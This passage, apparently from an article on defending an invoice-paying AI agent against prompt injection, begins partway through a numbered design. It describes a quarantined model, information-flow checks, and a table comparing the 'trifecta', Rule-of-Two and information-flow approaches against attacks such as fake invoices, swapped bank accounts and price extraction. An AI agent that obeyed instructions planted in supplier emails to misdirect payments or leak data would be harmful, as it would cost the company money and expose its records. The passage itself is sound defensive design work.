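2. A quarantined model reads each invoice and returns only an order number and a total.
3. Software looks up the order. It takes the amount from the order and the bank account from the supplier's record, both of which staff entered.
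4. It pays if the goods have arrived, the order is unpaid and the invoice total matches. Anything else goes to staff.
5. For a question, the quarantined model drafts an answer using only that supplier's orders. Software checks the labels and sends the answer to the address on file.

The order number still comes from an untrusted email, so a strict action policy would block every payment unless the designer makes an exception for that number. The exception is small because a message can only pick one of the open orders, which is about 5.3 bits of influence if 40 are open (log₂ 40). A stranger who guessed a real order number could at most make the company pay a real supplier what it already owed.

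| | Trifecta: no outgoing email or web | Rule of Two: a person approves everything | Information-flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor asks for prices | Stopped, if the payment reference is fixed | Stopped if the approver notices | Stopped |
| Invoice for goods nobody ordered | Not stopped | Stopped if the approver notices | Stopped |
| Thief supplies a new bank account | Not stopped | Stopped if the approver notices | Goes to staff, who may still be deceived |
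| Supplier bills twice | Not stopped | Stopped if the approver notices | Stopped |
| Weekly work left for people | 30 replies | 200 approvals | 20 discrepancies |

The information-flow version works best partly because paying invoices is routine. It requires accurate order records and someone to write the program and label the data. An unusual but reasonable request, such as an agreed surcharge for fast delivery, would always have to wait for a person to review it. If most invoices were like that, supervision would be simpler and leave staff with about as much work. A thief with access to a supplier's mailbox could still read answers about that supplier's orders.

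The rebuilt agent still has all three parts of the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties, but no single model both reads a supplier's email and controls a payment. Its software checks could count as the "reliable means of validation" that Meta accepts in place of human approval.

The company could enforce the same rule in the payment service. The service would accept only an order number and look up the account and amount itself, so even a different or hijacked agent couldn't choose the payee. An attacker would then have to change the supplier's record to redirect the money, so the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to edit that record. The company could also hold payments until the end of the day so that staff could review them.
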